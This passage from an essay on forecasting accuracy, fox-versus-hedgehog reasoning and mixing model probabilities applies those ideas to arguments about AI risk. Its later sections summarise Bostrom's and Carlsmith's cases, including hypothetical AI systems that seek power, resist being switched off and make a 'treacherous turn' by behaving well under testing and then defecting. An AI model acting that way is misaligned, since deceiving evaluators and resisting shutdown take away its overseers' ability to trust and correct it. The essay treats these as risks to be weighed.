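| Training in probability | −0.17 | 3% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | 1% |
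| Rating oneself as a hedgehog | 0.09 | 1% |
| Need for closure | 0.03 | 0.1% |

The three measures of style come last. With a correlation of 0.10, the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters would be the more accurate about 53% of the time. The one who scored higher on the reasoning test would be the more accurate about 57% of the time. Updating appears to predict accuracy far better, but part of its effect comes from the scoring, which averaged each forecaster's accuracy over the days a question was open. This favored anyone who revised as the deadline approached. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared.

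Mellers and colleagues call only one of the three style measures, actively open-minded thinking, a significant predictor of accuracy. This overstates the gap between that measure and the fox–hedgehog rating. The rating's correlation with accuracy, 0.09, is almost as large as that of open-minded thinking and is in the direction Tetlock would expect, with hedgehogs less accurate. In a sample of 743, chance alone would produce a correlation that large only once or twice in a hundred tries, which usually counts as significant. Both measures appear to have predicted accuracy about equally weakly.

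The study helps with one doubt about Tetlock's original result, that foxes might simply be cleverer. Self-rated hedgehogs did no worse than foxes on the reasoning tests, though actively open-minded thinkers did somewhat better. Once the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer significantly predicted accuracy, although a small effect remained in a more elaborate model.

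### Whether the self-rating was a fair test

The paper describes its fox–hedgehog measure as a single question that summarised Berlin's distinction and asked people which type they were when making predictions, on a scale from 1 (very fox-like) to 5 (very hedgehog-like). But its results table gives scores from 1.9 to 6, and neither of those scores is possible if each person gave one whole-number answer from 1 to 5.

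A likely explanation comes from the Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a feedback page for participants in the tournament. It describes a scale from 1 (fox) to 7 (hedgehog), based on several statements such as "I often step outside my preferred framework and look at events from other perspectives". The average was 3.81 and the standard deviation 0.52, almost exactly the 3.82 and 0.54 in the paper. If the published figures come from this longer scale, the paper is wrong to call the average forecaster slightly hedgehog-like. That description would fit a five-point scale, where the midpoint is 3, but the midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, which puts 3.8 slightly on the fox side.

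It is therefore unclear which measure produced the correlation of 0.09. If it was the single question, noise in the answers would have lowered the correlation, but probably not by much. Even if only half of the variation in answers reflected real differences between people, the true correlation would be about 0.13, still well below the correlation for the reasoning test. If it was the longer scale, the objection to using a single question does not apply.

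The narrow spread of scores is a bigger problem, because a trait can matter a great deal across the whole range of people and still predict little within a group who are nearly all alike. With a standard deviation of 0.52 on a seven-point scale, about two thirds of the forecasters would have scored between 3.3 and 4.3. Very few of them were committed hedgehogs. They had volunteered to make numerical forecasts on dozens of unrelated questions, from the Taiwanese election to Greek debt, which probably appeals less to people with a single theory of history. Tetlock had compared professional experts who differed much more.

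### How open-mindedness helps

The small advantage of actively open-minded thinkers seems to come largely from gathering more information. Haran and colleagues tested this in three online studies. In the first, 183 people saw a screen of scattered objects, such as balls of four colours, for four seconds and then judged which kind was most common. They could look again as often as they liked, and did so 5.7 times on average. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking looked more often and judged more accurately, and the extra looks accounted for their advantage on this task.

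In the second study the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight, and open-mindedness then made no difference to accuracy. But the participants had no earlier opinion to defend, so the experiment could not show whether open-minded people treat unwelcome evidence more fairly. Fairness to unwelcome evidence is the part of the trait most closely related to the failure of Tetlock's hedgehogs, who stayed confident when their forecasts failed.

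In the third study, two hundred people predicted the winners of ten real American football games from an unnamed week in a past season, and could ask for up to ten facts about each game. Open-minded people again asked for more. In the six games that the team with the better record won, the facts helped and open-minded people did better. In the other four games, which were upsets, people who had gathered more facts did considerably worse, and open-mindedness gave no advantage.

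Diligent research improves accuracy when the available evidence supports the correct answer. It usually does for questions like those in the tournament, where a forecaster can look up polls, prices and the date of the last missile test. This is less certain for an event with no close precedent, where an extra week of reading may add little relevant evidence.

### Reading style from written reasoning

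People are often poor judges of how they think, so another approach is to look at what they write. Forecasters in the IARPA tournaments could attach a short explanation, or rationale, to each probability. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to score these rationales for two habits that resemble fox-like thinking.

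One is the use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. This is an inside view, which reasons from the details of the case at hand. Another forecaster took an outside view, which reasons from the record of similar cases, and noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The researchers trained a program to detect comparison classes using pairs of rationales from 100 questions, where only one rationale in each pair used a comparison class. The program learned to pick up words such as "last", "average" and "year".

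The other habit is dialectical complexity, which means weighing considerations that support different conclusions, typically with words like "however". The software distinguished it from elaborative complexity, where a writer adds reasons for the same conclusion, typically with words like "moreover".

Among 485 paid forecasters in a 2019 tournament, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with comparison-class use, 0.20 with dialectical complexity, and 0.11 with elaborative complexity. The correlation with the length of the rationale was also about 0.11. Including reasons against the conclusion was therefore more closely associated with accuracy than giving many reasons.

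In the Good Judgment Project's data the correlations were higher, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. But these figures pool everyone from untrained people working alone to teams of superforecasters, whom the project selected for their outstanding records. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. Trained forecasters also used more comparison classes, and people in teams wrote with more dialectical complexity, so part of the correlation may reflect who got training or teammates. The 2019 figures are a safer guide to differences in personal habit.

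In the fourth year of the tournament, forecasters in this study also ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. These self-reports correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the software's scores for the same people correlated with it at 0.33. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29. If people misreport something as concrete as whether they looked at past cases, they are unlikely to be reliable about something as vague as whether they are foxes. The weak results for self-rated style may therefore understate how much style matters.

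Neither habit is quite the same as being a fox, though. A forecaster who answers every question by looking up how often similar events have happened uses comparison classes constantly but has only one method. Dialectical complexity is closer, because it requires at least two conflicting considerations. But these can come from the same theory, as when an economist weighs a tax cut's effect on spending against its effect on interest rates.

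### Sixty markers scored by language models

A large language model can follow an argument to some extent, which software that counts words cannot do. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, drew up sixty markers of good and bad reasoning, each with a short definition in plain English. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales from the tournament, giving each marker 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial evidence and 2 for clear evidence. A statistical procedure then combined the marker scores into one score per rationale.

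The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.06 for a combination of older text methods that included the comparison-class program. The correlations with forecasters' average accuracy over a season were 0.51 and 0.39. Even a well-reasoned forecast of 10% will look bad one time in ten, but luck matters less over many questions, so the correlation is higher for people than for single forecasts.

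Several of the markers that counted against a forecaster resemble hedgehog thinking:

- Simplification bias means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. It had the largest negative weight in predicting a forecaster's accuracy.
- Inside view means analysing only the case at hand, without asking what past cases suggest. It had the third-largest negative weight for forecasters.
- Extreme confidence means writing that something will or will not happen, or is nearly certain. It had the largest negative weight in predicting the accuracy of single forecasts.

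The resemblance has limits. Half of the rationales were no more than 35 words, so they may leave out much of what the forecaster considered. Confidence is also different from thinking style. Another marker, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible, had a positive weight for single forecasts after the procedure adjusted for extreme confidence and the other markers. Some outcomes really are close to impossible, especially a few days before a deadline, and forecasters are right to say so.

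The largest positive weights also have little to do with fox thinking. The most important marker was whether the stated probability matched the written explanation. For forecasters, the next most important was attention to how much time the question had left, followed by agreement with a teammate. Only people in teams can agree with teammates, so this last marker partly identifies people the researchers had assigned to teams, who forecast better anyway. Forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to predict did slightly better on average, which was one of the few results that contradicted the researchers' expectations.

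### Doubts about the markers

GPT-4o's training data covers the years 2011 to 2015, so the model may have known how the tournament's questions turned out, which could have influenced its scores. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same weights to a separate study with new questions, which resolved in the summer of 2025, long after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. The participants had written these rationales before any teamwork began, which also removes most of the concern about teammates.

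Some of the predictive power could also come from the forecasters' probabilities and not from the way they think, and this doubt is harder to remove. The model was given each forecaster's probability along with the explanation so that it could check whether the two matched, but a forecast of 99% may also have made the reasoning look overconfident.

This also makes comparing the markers with human readers less fair than it looks. Experienced forecasters had rated 5,190 of the tournament rationales for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. Their ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the markers. They tended to rate longer rationales higher, though length had almost no connection with accuracy, and they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence. In the later study, a different group rated how helpful each rationale was. Their ratings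 predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did (0.19 against 0.16), but were worse at telling good forecasters from bad (0.33 against 0.46). Readers' impressions of how well someone reasons therefore help predict accuracy, but how much seems to depend on the setting.

The markers were much more useful for identifying poor forecasters than for identifying the best. Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by their combined score. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations from the lowest group to the third-lowest, by 0.12 across the three middle groups, and by only 0.08 across the top three. For single forecasts, nearly all of the improvement came in the bottom third. Visible faults in an explanation are therefore a useful warning, but a lack of them does not show that the forecaster is exceptional.

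Past accuracy was the better predictor where it was available. It correlated with a forecaster's accuracy in the next season at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.55 for the markers in the same test. But the markers need only a written explanation, so they could be used on people without a track record. They may not work on long essays written to persuade, and no known study has used them, or any other measure of cognitive style, on prominent AI risk arguers.

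### What survives of the fox claim

None of these studies repeats Tetlock's original test, which gave professional experts his full questionnaire and asked them questions reaching up to five years ahead. The tournament questions stayed open for about three and a half months on average, and the forecasters were mostly volunteers with little interest in grand theories. The weak results for self-rated style therefore do not refute Tetlock, but they make it hard to treat "foxes" as a type of person whom a questionnaire can reliably identify and who will forecast much better than others.

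The best-supported part of the claim is that people tend to forecast political questions a few months ahead more accurately if they check what happened in similar cases, admit what counts against their conclusion and do not treat a complicated situation as simple and settled. These reasoning habits can be partly taught. People randomly assigned to training used more comparison classes and more statistical reasoning than people who weren't, and their forecasts were more accurate, although nobody has shown that the change in reasoning caused the gain in accuracy.

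There is much less evidence that using many theories improves accuracy. None of the measures that predicted accuracy counts how many theories a forecaster uses, and someone with a single theory could score well on most of them by checking it against past cases and taking objections seriously. The argument about AI risk starts from the claim that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. It should instead start from the narrower claim that people who give simplistic, overconfident explanations that ignore precedent tend to forecast worse. That could justify some doubt about a pessimist or sceptic who shows those faults, but not about one who merely reasons from one big idea.

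## Following one argument or weighing several

Reasoning from one big idea is not a fault in itself, and people with several ideas still have to decide what to do when those ideas conflict. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared two approaches in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker uses a single model of the world, breaks a decision into key questions, takes a best guess on each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives imply about the decision and limits the influence of the uncertain ones.

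Karnofsky thought his two methods overlapped substantially with Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes. But one person can switch between the methods, and Karnofsky used both.

### A huge number with weak support

Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, and the other does basic research that might help humanity colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each, then cuts the estimates to allow for errors. They cut the vaccination estimate by 50% twice, leaving a quarter of it. They cut the space estimate by 95% for speculative assumptions, 75% for a weaker organisation, 80% for less support from experts and 95% for a worse track record among charities of that kind, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the other's, which is quite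 possible when that figure includes everyone who might ever live on other planets.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts, including the calculation. The space charity's enormous figure counts in its favour, but only a little, because it rests on guesses. The vaccination charity has better organisation, expert support and a better track record, so the cluster thinker chooses it. On this approach, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as important.

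An argument's robustness limits its weight. Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean roughly the odds that the argument's conclusion would survive more information and better analysis. If a calculation is robust enough, as in some engineering problems, following one argument and weighing several give the same answer.

### Karnofsky's reasons for using both

Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, mainly because one wrong step can make a long chain of reasoning fail. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The case depends on ten propositions, and Hanson gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If 80% were right for all ten, the chance that they all hold would be about 11%. If the right probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, that chance would fall to about 1 in 750,000.

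He also argues that people already know not to trust a clever chain of reasoning when their judgment is impaired. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value should not jump, however high the estimate. Lowering the estimate to allow for drunkenness doesn't help much, because the drunk person has to decide how much to lower it. When an action's main effects will be ones nobody has thought of, Karnofsky expects common-sense morality and expert opinion to be better guides than a list of foreseen outcomes.

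His most testable claim is that successful prediction systems, in finance, software and politics, combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating. Good evidence supports combining models. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a comparison by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, who found that combined forecasts can do well against single models. But the top scores in Tetlock's study went to statistical models that applied one method to every question. Prediction systems also combine numbers by a fixed rule, and people can score the results repeatedly. The success of combined forecasts is some reason not to rely on a single model, but it doesn't show that weighing perspectives in one's head works equally well.

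Sequence thinking has other advantages, and Karnofsky believes the world needs more of it. It lets people see where an argument leads when they set conventional wisdom aside, so it is a better source of new ideas. It also produces the deep understanding needed to predict events in unfamiliar conditions, where past patterns are little help. Karnofsky says he at first resisted some arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later decided that their proponents had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought. As a compromise, he explores with sequence thinking and makes the final choice with cluster thinking.

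Robert Wiblin, commenting on the post, conjectured that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes but make them in the cases that matter most. Suppose a cluster thinker gives the space charity full marks for potential impact while believing that the solar system is all there is. If astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, the decision does not change, because the charity already has full marks. Karnofsky replied that leaving the decision unchanged could be quite rational, and he denied that cluster thinking gives worse results on average. He told another commenter, the former GiveWell employee Nick Beckstead, that a moderately certain argument can count for a lot if the matter is important enough, and that only extremely uncertain arguments have to count for little. How much an argument about AI risk should count therefore depends largely on how uncertain it is, which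 people disagree about.

### Mixing the models' probabilities

Cluster thinking ends in a decision, often without settling how likely anything is. People who argue about AI risk usually want a probability. The standard way to get one from several models is to multiply each model's probability by a weight and add up the results:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the event if the first model is right, and the weight w₁ is the chance that that model is right. The weights add up to 1. Beckstead suggested the same kind of sum for expected values in his comments on Karnofsky's post.

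The table applies the formula to two imaginary people, with invented numbers.

| | Weight | Model's probability of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, model 1 | 0.5 | 95% | 47.5% |
| Pessimist, model 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 3.0% |
| Pessimist, model 3 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Pessimist's total** | 1.0 | | **50.7%** |
| Sceptic, model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Sceptic, model 2 | 0.1 | 20% | 2.0% |
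| **Sceptic's total** | 1.0 | | **2.09%** |

Mixing models moves both people away from the extremes. If each had used only their favourite model, the pessimist's probability would have been 950 times the sceptic's. After mixing, it is about 24 times the sceptic's, which is still a serious disagreement.

The sceptic's total comes almost entirely from the second model, which they think is probably wrong. If their favourite model gave zero instead of 0.1%, the total would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%. If they halved the second model's weight, it would fall to 1.1%. So anyone who wants to change the sceptic's mind, in either direction, should argue about the second model. The formula differs from cluster thinking here, because although a model with a weight of 0.1 can never add more than 10 percentage points, even 2 points far outweigh the favourite model's 0.1%.

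The formula assumes that exactly one of the models is right. Karnofsky replied to Beckstead that his perspectives don't fit this assumption, because expert opinion and a track record can both be informative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, described the opposite assumption, that every model supplies independent information, and pointed out that neither assumption is strictly true.

The choice between these assumptions can make a big difference. Three independent pieces of evidence that would each move someone from even odds to 75% together justify about 96%. If the person treats them as three rival models and mixes them, the answer stays at 75%, which is too low. Mixing is meant for theories that conflict and shouldn't be used to combine separate pieces of evidence that agree.

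### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even people with only one theory have to do some mixing, because the theory might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for reports that put the risk of some catastrophe extremely low. Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

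P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. The reader's estimate can't fall below one in a million, however small the report's figure is.

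One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found and corrected a gap in the safety case, and the estimated risk remained tiny.

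Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a flaw in an argument raises an estimate close to zero, even though the flaw could have overstated the risk, because nearly every alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. If a pessimist's argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it is, the pessimist should say about 86%. A sceptic whose argument gives one in a million, with a 5% chance that it is flawed and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is, should say about 0.1%.

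Another objection is that this makes every risk look alarming, since no argument is certain to be sound. But adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments are wrong. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes: they should evaporate; if they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge; and dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Someone defending a very low probability therefore needs several separate arguments, as a fox would have.

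In AI, though, few people rely on probabilities like one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on how the public should assess risks, notes that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A small chance that the argument is wrong makes almost no difference to a figure such as 10%, so what matters is whether that chance is large.

### The case for staying with one theory

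If one of the theories is correct, mixing it with the others makes the forecast worse. For example, if the pessimist's 95% model is right, adding two wrong models lowers the forecast to 51%, and a hedgehog who ignored them would have done better.

But the pessimist doesn't know which model is right, and by their own weights, mixing the models gives a lower average penalty. On the shorter Brier scale, the penalty for announcing the wrong probability is the squared gap between that probability and the correct one. If the pessimist says 95%, the penalty is zero if the first model is right, 0.72 if the second is and 0.88 if the third is. The average, weighted by the chance that each model is right, is 0.39. For the mixed forecast of 51%, it is 0.20.

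The weights can also change as evidence comes in. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) describes Bayesian model averaging, in which a model gains weight in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose two models start with equal weights, one model gave each of five events an 80% chance, the other gave each 40%, and all five occur. The better model is then favoured by 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, which gives it a weight of 97%. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), forecasters lose little by dropping a model whose weight has become small. A correct theory therefore soon outweighs its rivals if its predictions differ from theirs. Theories of AI catastrophe are harder to separate this way, because two of them can agree about the next five years and disagree only about what comes later.

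Another complaint is that the weights are arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt raised a version of this, that the answer depends on how the models are split. If the pessimist gave three models equal weight, the answer would be 35%. If they then counted a slight variation on the 95% model as a fourth, the answer would rise to 50%, although they had learned almost nothing.

Research on economic forecasting is partly reassuring about choosing weights. When forecasters combine several forecasts, elaborately chosen weights often do no better than equal ones, a result called the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, gives the common explanation that the gain from ideal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising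 amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two forecasting methods beat their simple average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data.

But weights do matter for AI risk. Economic models of the same quantity often give fairly similar forecasts, whereas the sceptic's two models give 0.1% and 20%. With equal weights, the sceptic would say 10% instead of 2%. A better reply is that nobody can avoid choosing weights. Someone who uses one theory gives it a weight of 1 and every other theory a weight of 0, which is also a judgment and usually harder to defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar point about risk management in general, where people have to act even though the probabilities are often imprecise and contested.

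A single explicit chain of reasoning is also easier to check, as Karnofsky agrees. Helen Toner commented on his post that cluster thinking can look a lot like rationalisation, where a person who loses one argument produces another. Beckstead worried about doing this himself. If he had ten arguments and a critic refuted one, he could say that nine were left, and critics rarely bother to refute several at once. Karnofsky conceded that he often mistakes rationalisation for sound judgment and vice versa. He added that sequence thinkers can rationalise too, by adjusting their guesses until they get the answer they want.

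Writing down the weights solves part of this problem. If a critic completely refutes the pessimist's first model, the other two take over its weight in proportion to their own, and the pessimist's probability has to fall from 51% to about 6%. A pessimist who still says 50% needs to explain why. Cotton-Barratt suggested that when two models disagree as sharply as these do, one of them is probably badly wrong. It may then be more useful to investigate why they disagree than to average them.

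### What a field gains from stubborn people

The best argument for hedgehogs may be that a field needs them even if their own probability estimates are poor. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists choosing between two theories of combustion when the evidence favours one by 51 to 49. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on the same theory, and nobody is left to discover that it is wrong. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks their persistence benefited geology, even if they were being unreasonable.

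He also built a mathematical model of the problem. A community of N scientists wants to find the structure of a molecule and has two methods. If n people use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is the most the method could achieve with unlimited effort and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. Assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the first method is:

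n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 scientists, k = 0.1, and two methods whose best possible chances of success are 60% and 30%. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 60%. The formula puts about 53 people on the better method and 47 on the worse one, which raises the chance to 89%. The first few dozen people bring the better method close to its 60% limit, so the rest add more by using the other one.

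Scientists need not be selfless to divide up like this. If they all want a prize that goes to one member of the winning group, some will move to the less crowded method to improve their own odds. With these numbers, they would settle at about two to one, and the community's chance of success would again be about 89%. Kitcher suggests that ambition, loyalty and perseverance can all help spread scientists across methods. But when he applied the idea to rival theories, he found it could be better to put everyone on the leading one if it was well ahead, or if acting at once was valuable enough.

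Later work suggests the benefits are more conditional. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that an earlier simulation had not shown any such benefit, and that seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built an alternative model in which a mix of explorers and followers did help, with one restriction. It is also a well-known result that scientists can do better when they share less information, because they don't all settle on the same approach too early. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, note that this holds only for especially hard problems. In their simulations, scientists with different standards did best when they shared everything they had tried, including what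 they thought worthless, because one scientist's failed attempt was sometimes what another needed.

One simple reply is that people can work on a theory without believing it. A researcher could spend ten years developing one account of how AI might cause a catastrophe, or of why it won't, and still give a mixed probability when asked. Kitcher objects that someone who only wants true beliefs has little reason to work on a theory that is probably false, and that the choice makes sense only as a contribution to what the whole community will learn. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a forum post, disagrees. It argues that a reasonable scientist would suspend judgment and happily explore either theory when the odds between them are 51 to 49, and that a neglected theory is attractive anyway because it offers more to discover.

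Whichever of them is right about motives, in Kitcher's models a field benefits from the work scientists put into a theory, not from their confidence in it. Du Toit helped geology by developing the case for continental drift, and he could have done so while privately giving it a 20% chance. The models also assume that scientists will recognise a correct answer when somebody finds one. Until that happens with AI risk, a committed pessimist or sceptic may be doing valuable work, but other people still have to decide how much weight to give the theory.

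## How to tell whether an AI risk argument rests on one theory

Before deciding how much weight to give a theory about AI risk, readers need to know how much of an argument depends on it. Five questions can help, and they apply in the same way to people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't:

- How many independent lines of support does the conclusion have?
- Would the conclusion survive if any one of them failed?
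- Does the author say what would change their mind?
- What did the author do when earlier predictions failed?
- How extreme is the stated probability, compared with the support for it?

The questions draw on research about political forecasting. Tetlock found, for example, that hedgehogs barely lowered their confidence after a failed forecast. No known study has tested whether the answers predict how accurate a claim about AI will be.

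### Why counting reasons is not enough

Suppose an author gives four reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being sound. If the reasons are independent and the conclusion needs all four, they have a 6% chance of establishing it. If they are independent and any one would be enough, the chance is 94%. But if all four depend on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single reason.

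When an argument lists many premises, its conclusion usually needs all of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the case for concern into six premises. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* assigns different probabilities to the same premises.

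| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Eli's review |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
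| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **30%** |

Most of the gap comes from two premises, the difficulty of building safe systems and the failure to contain unsafe ones. Using the reviewer's figures for only those two would raise Carlsmith's total from 5% to 19%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he made his own estimates without looking at Carlsmith's, and later thought 4% was closer. All three people used the same argument, but the highest answer is several times the lowest.

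Carlsmith's argument depends on all six of its premises together, rather than drawing separate support from each, so it could fail at any of them. He writes that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of them were false.

The number of premises can also affect the answer. Someone who never gives any premise more than 90% can reach a total of at most about 53% with six premises, or 28% with twelve. Sceptics can exploit this bias by listing everything that has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and pessimists by listing everything that has to go right to avoid one. Carlsmith mentions the bias and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen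 without all six being true, and would add a percentage point or two to allow for that.

An author's confidence doesn't show how many theories they used either. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A commenter objected that this meant being 95% confident that no such catastrophe would happen, which seemed far too confident. A reader who thinks that unprecedented disasters almost never happen might find 5% alarmingly high. Carlsmith's modest figure doesn't show that he used several theories, since he reached it through a single chain of reasoning. A stated probability is suspicious only when it is more extreme than the support for it justifies.

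### Two arguments for concern

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for concern about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its central idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an intelligent agent many of the same intermediate goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and protect itself, even though nobody gave it either goal.

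Instrumental convergence does not imply catastrophe on its own. Bostrom adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. He also argues that a single system might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Carlsmith points out that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Intelligence and good goals could tend to go together in practice, so the argument needs a further reason to expect bad goals. Bostrom supplies one by describing how simple instructions can go wrong, as when a machine told to make people smile does it by paralysing their faces.

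These examples would still be worrying without instrumental convergence, but much less likely to end in human extinction. People could notice the mistake and switch the machine off, because it would have no reason to resist. Bostrom's argument for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on one theory of how capable agents behave.

Bostrom admits in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and that he may have missed something that would overturn his conclusions. This is unusually candid, but it doesn't identify what evidence readers should look for. Part of his argument also makes such evidence harder to find. He warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed. Safe and dangerous systems would then pass the same tests, so people would learn very little from a pass. This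 could be true, but reassuring test results can't easily refute a theory that predicts them.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives no overall probability of catastrophe, so it contains no estimate that could be called extreme. His later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), explores how people would live if AI development went well. It doesn't retract the earlier warning or give the likelihood of either outcome.

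Carlsmith notes that he relies less than some earlier writers on very rapid progress or on one system dominating the world. His argument would hold without either, but it depends more on power-seeking, and he considers something like instrumental convergence the strongest reason to expect that. He briefly explores an alternative based on how trained systems behave in new situations, but thinks the argument is strongest when it assumes that they plan to pursue objectives. Someone who finds both Bostrom and Carlsmith persuasive should not count them as two independent sources of support.

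*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) distinguishes the claim that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones from the claim that such systems will seek power to achieve them. Carlsmith's third premise combines the two, but they need separate evidence. A reader might accept that training often produces the wrong goals but doubt that power-seeking follows, or accept the theory of power-seeking but expect engineers to get the goals right.

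Carlsmith does much better than Bostrom at saying what could prove him wrong. He describes how nearly every premise might fail. For instance, specialised systems working together might do most valuable tasks without making broad plans, or training might remove most of the tendency to seek power. He chose 2070 partly because many readers can expect to live to see whether the claims were right. He also takes an outside view of his own argument, writing that detailed visions of the future like this one generally turn out wrong.

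His estimate was never very firm. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he raised it to more than 10%. This shows he was willing to revise his view, but he didn't explain the change in the note announcing it, so readers can't judge whether he had good reasons. On these tests, the report relies mainly on one theory but handles it as good forecasters tend to handle theirs.

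### Two arguments for doubt

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, but he doesn't think human-level AI is impossible. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes building it from systems that learn how the world works, mostly by observing it, and use that knowledge to plan.

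LeCun has given several reasons for his view of language models. One is that text contains too little information about the physical world. Another is that a model producing one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) doesn't plan ahead. In talks he has added that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

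(1 − e)ⁿ

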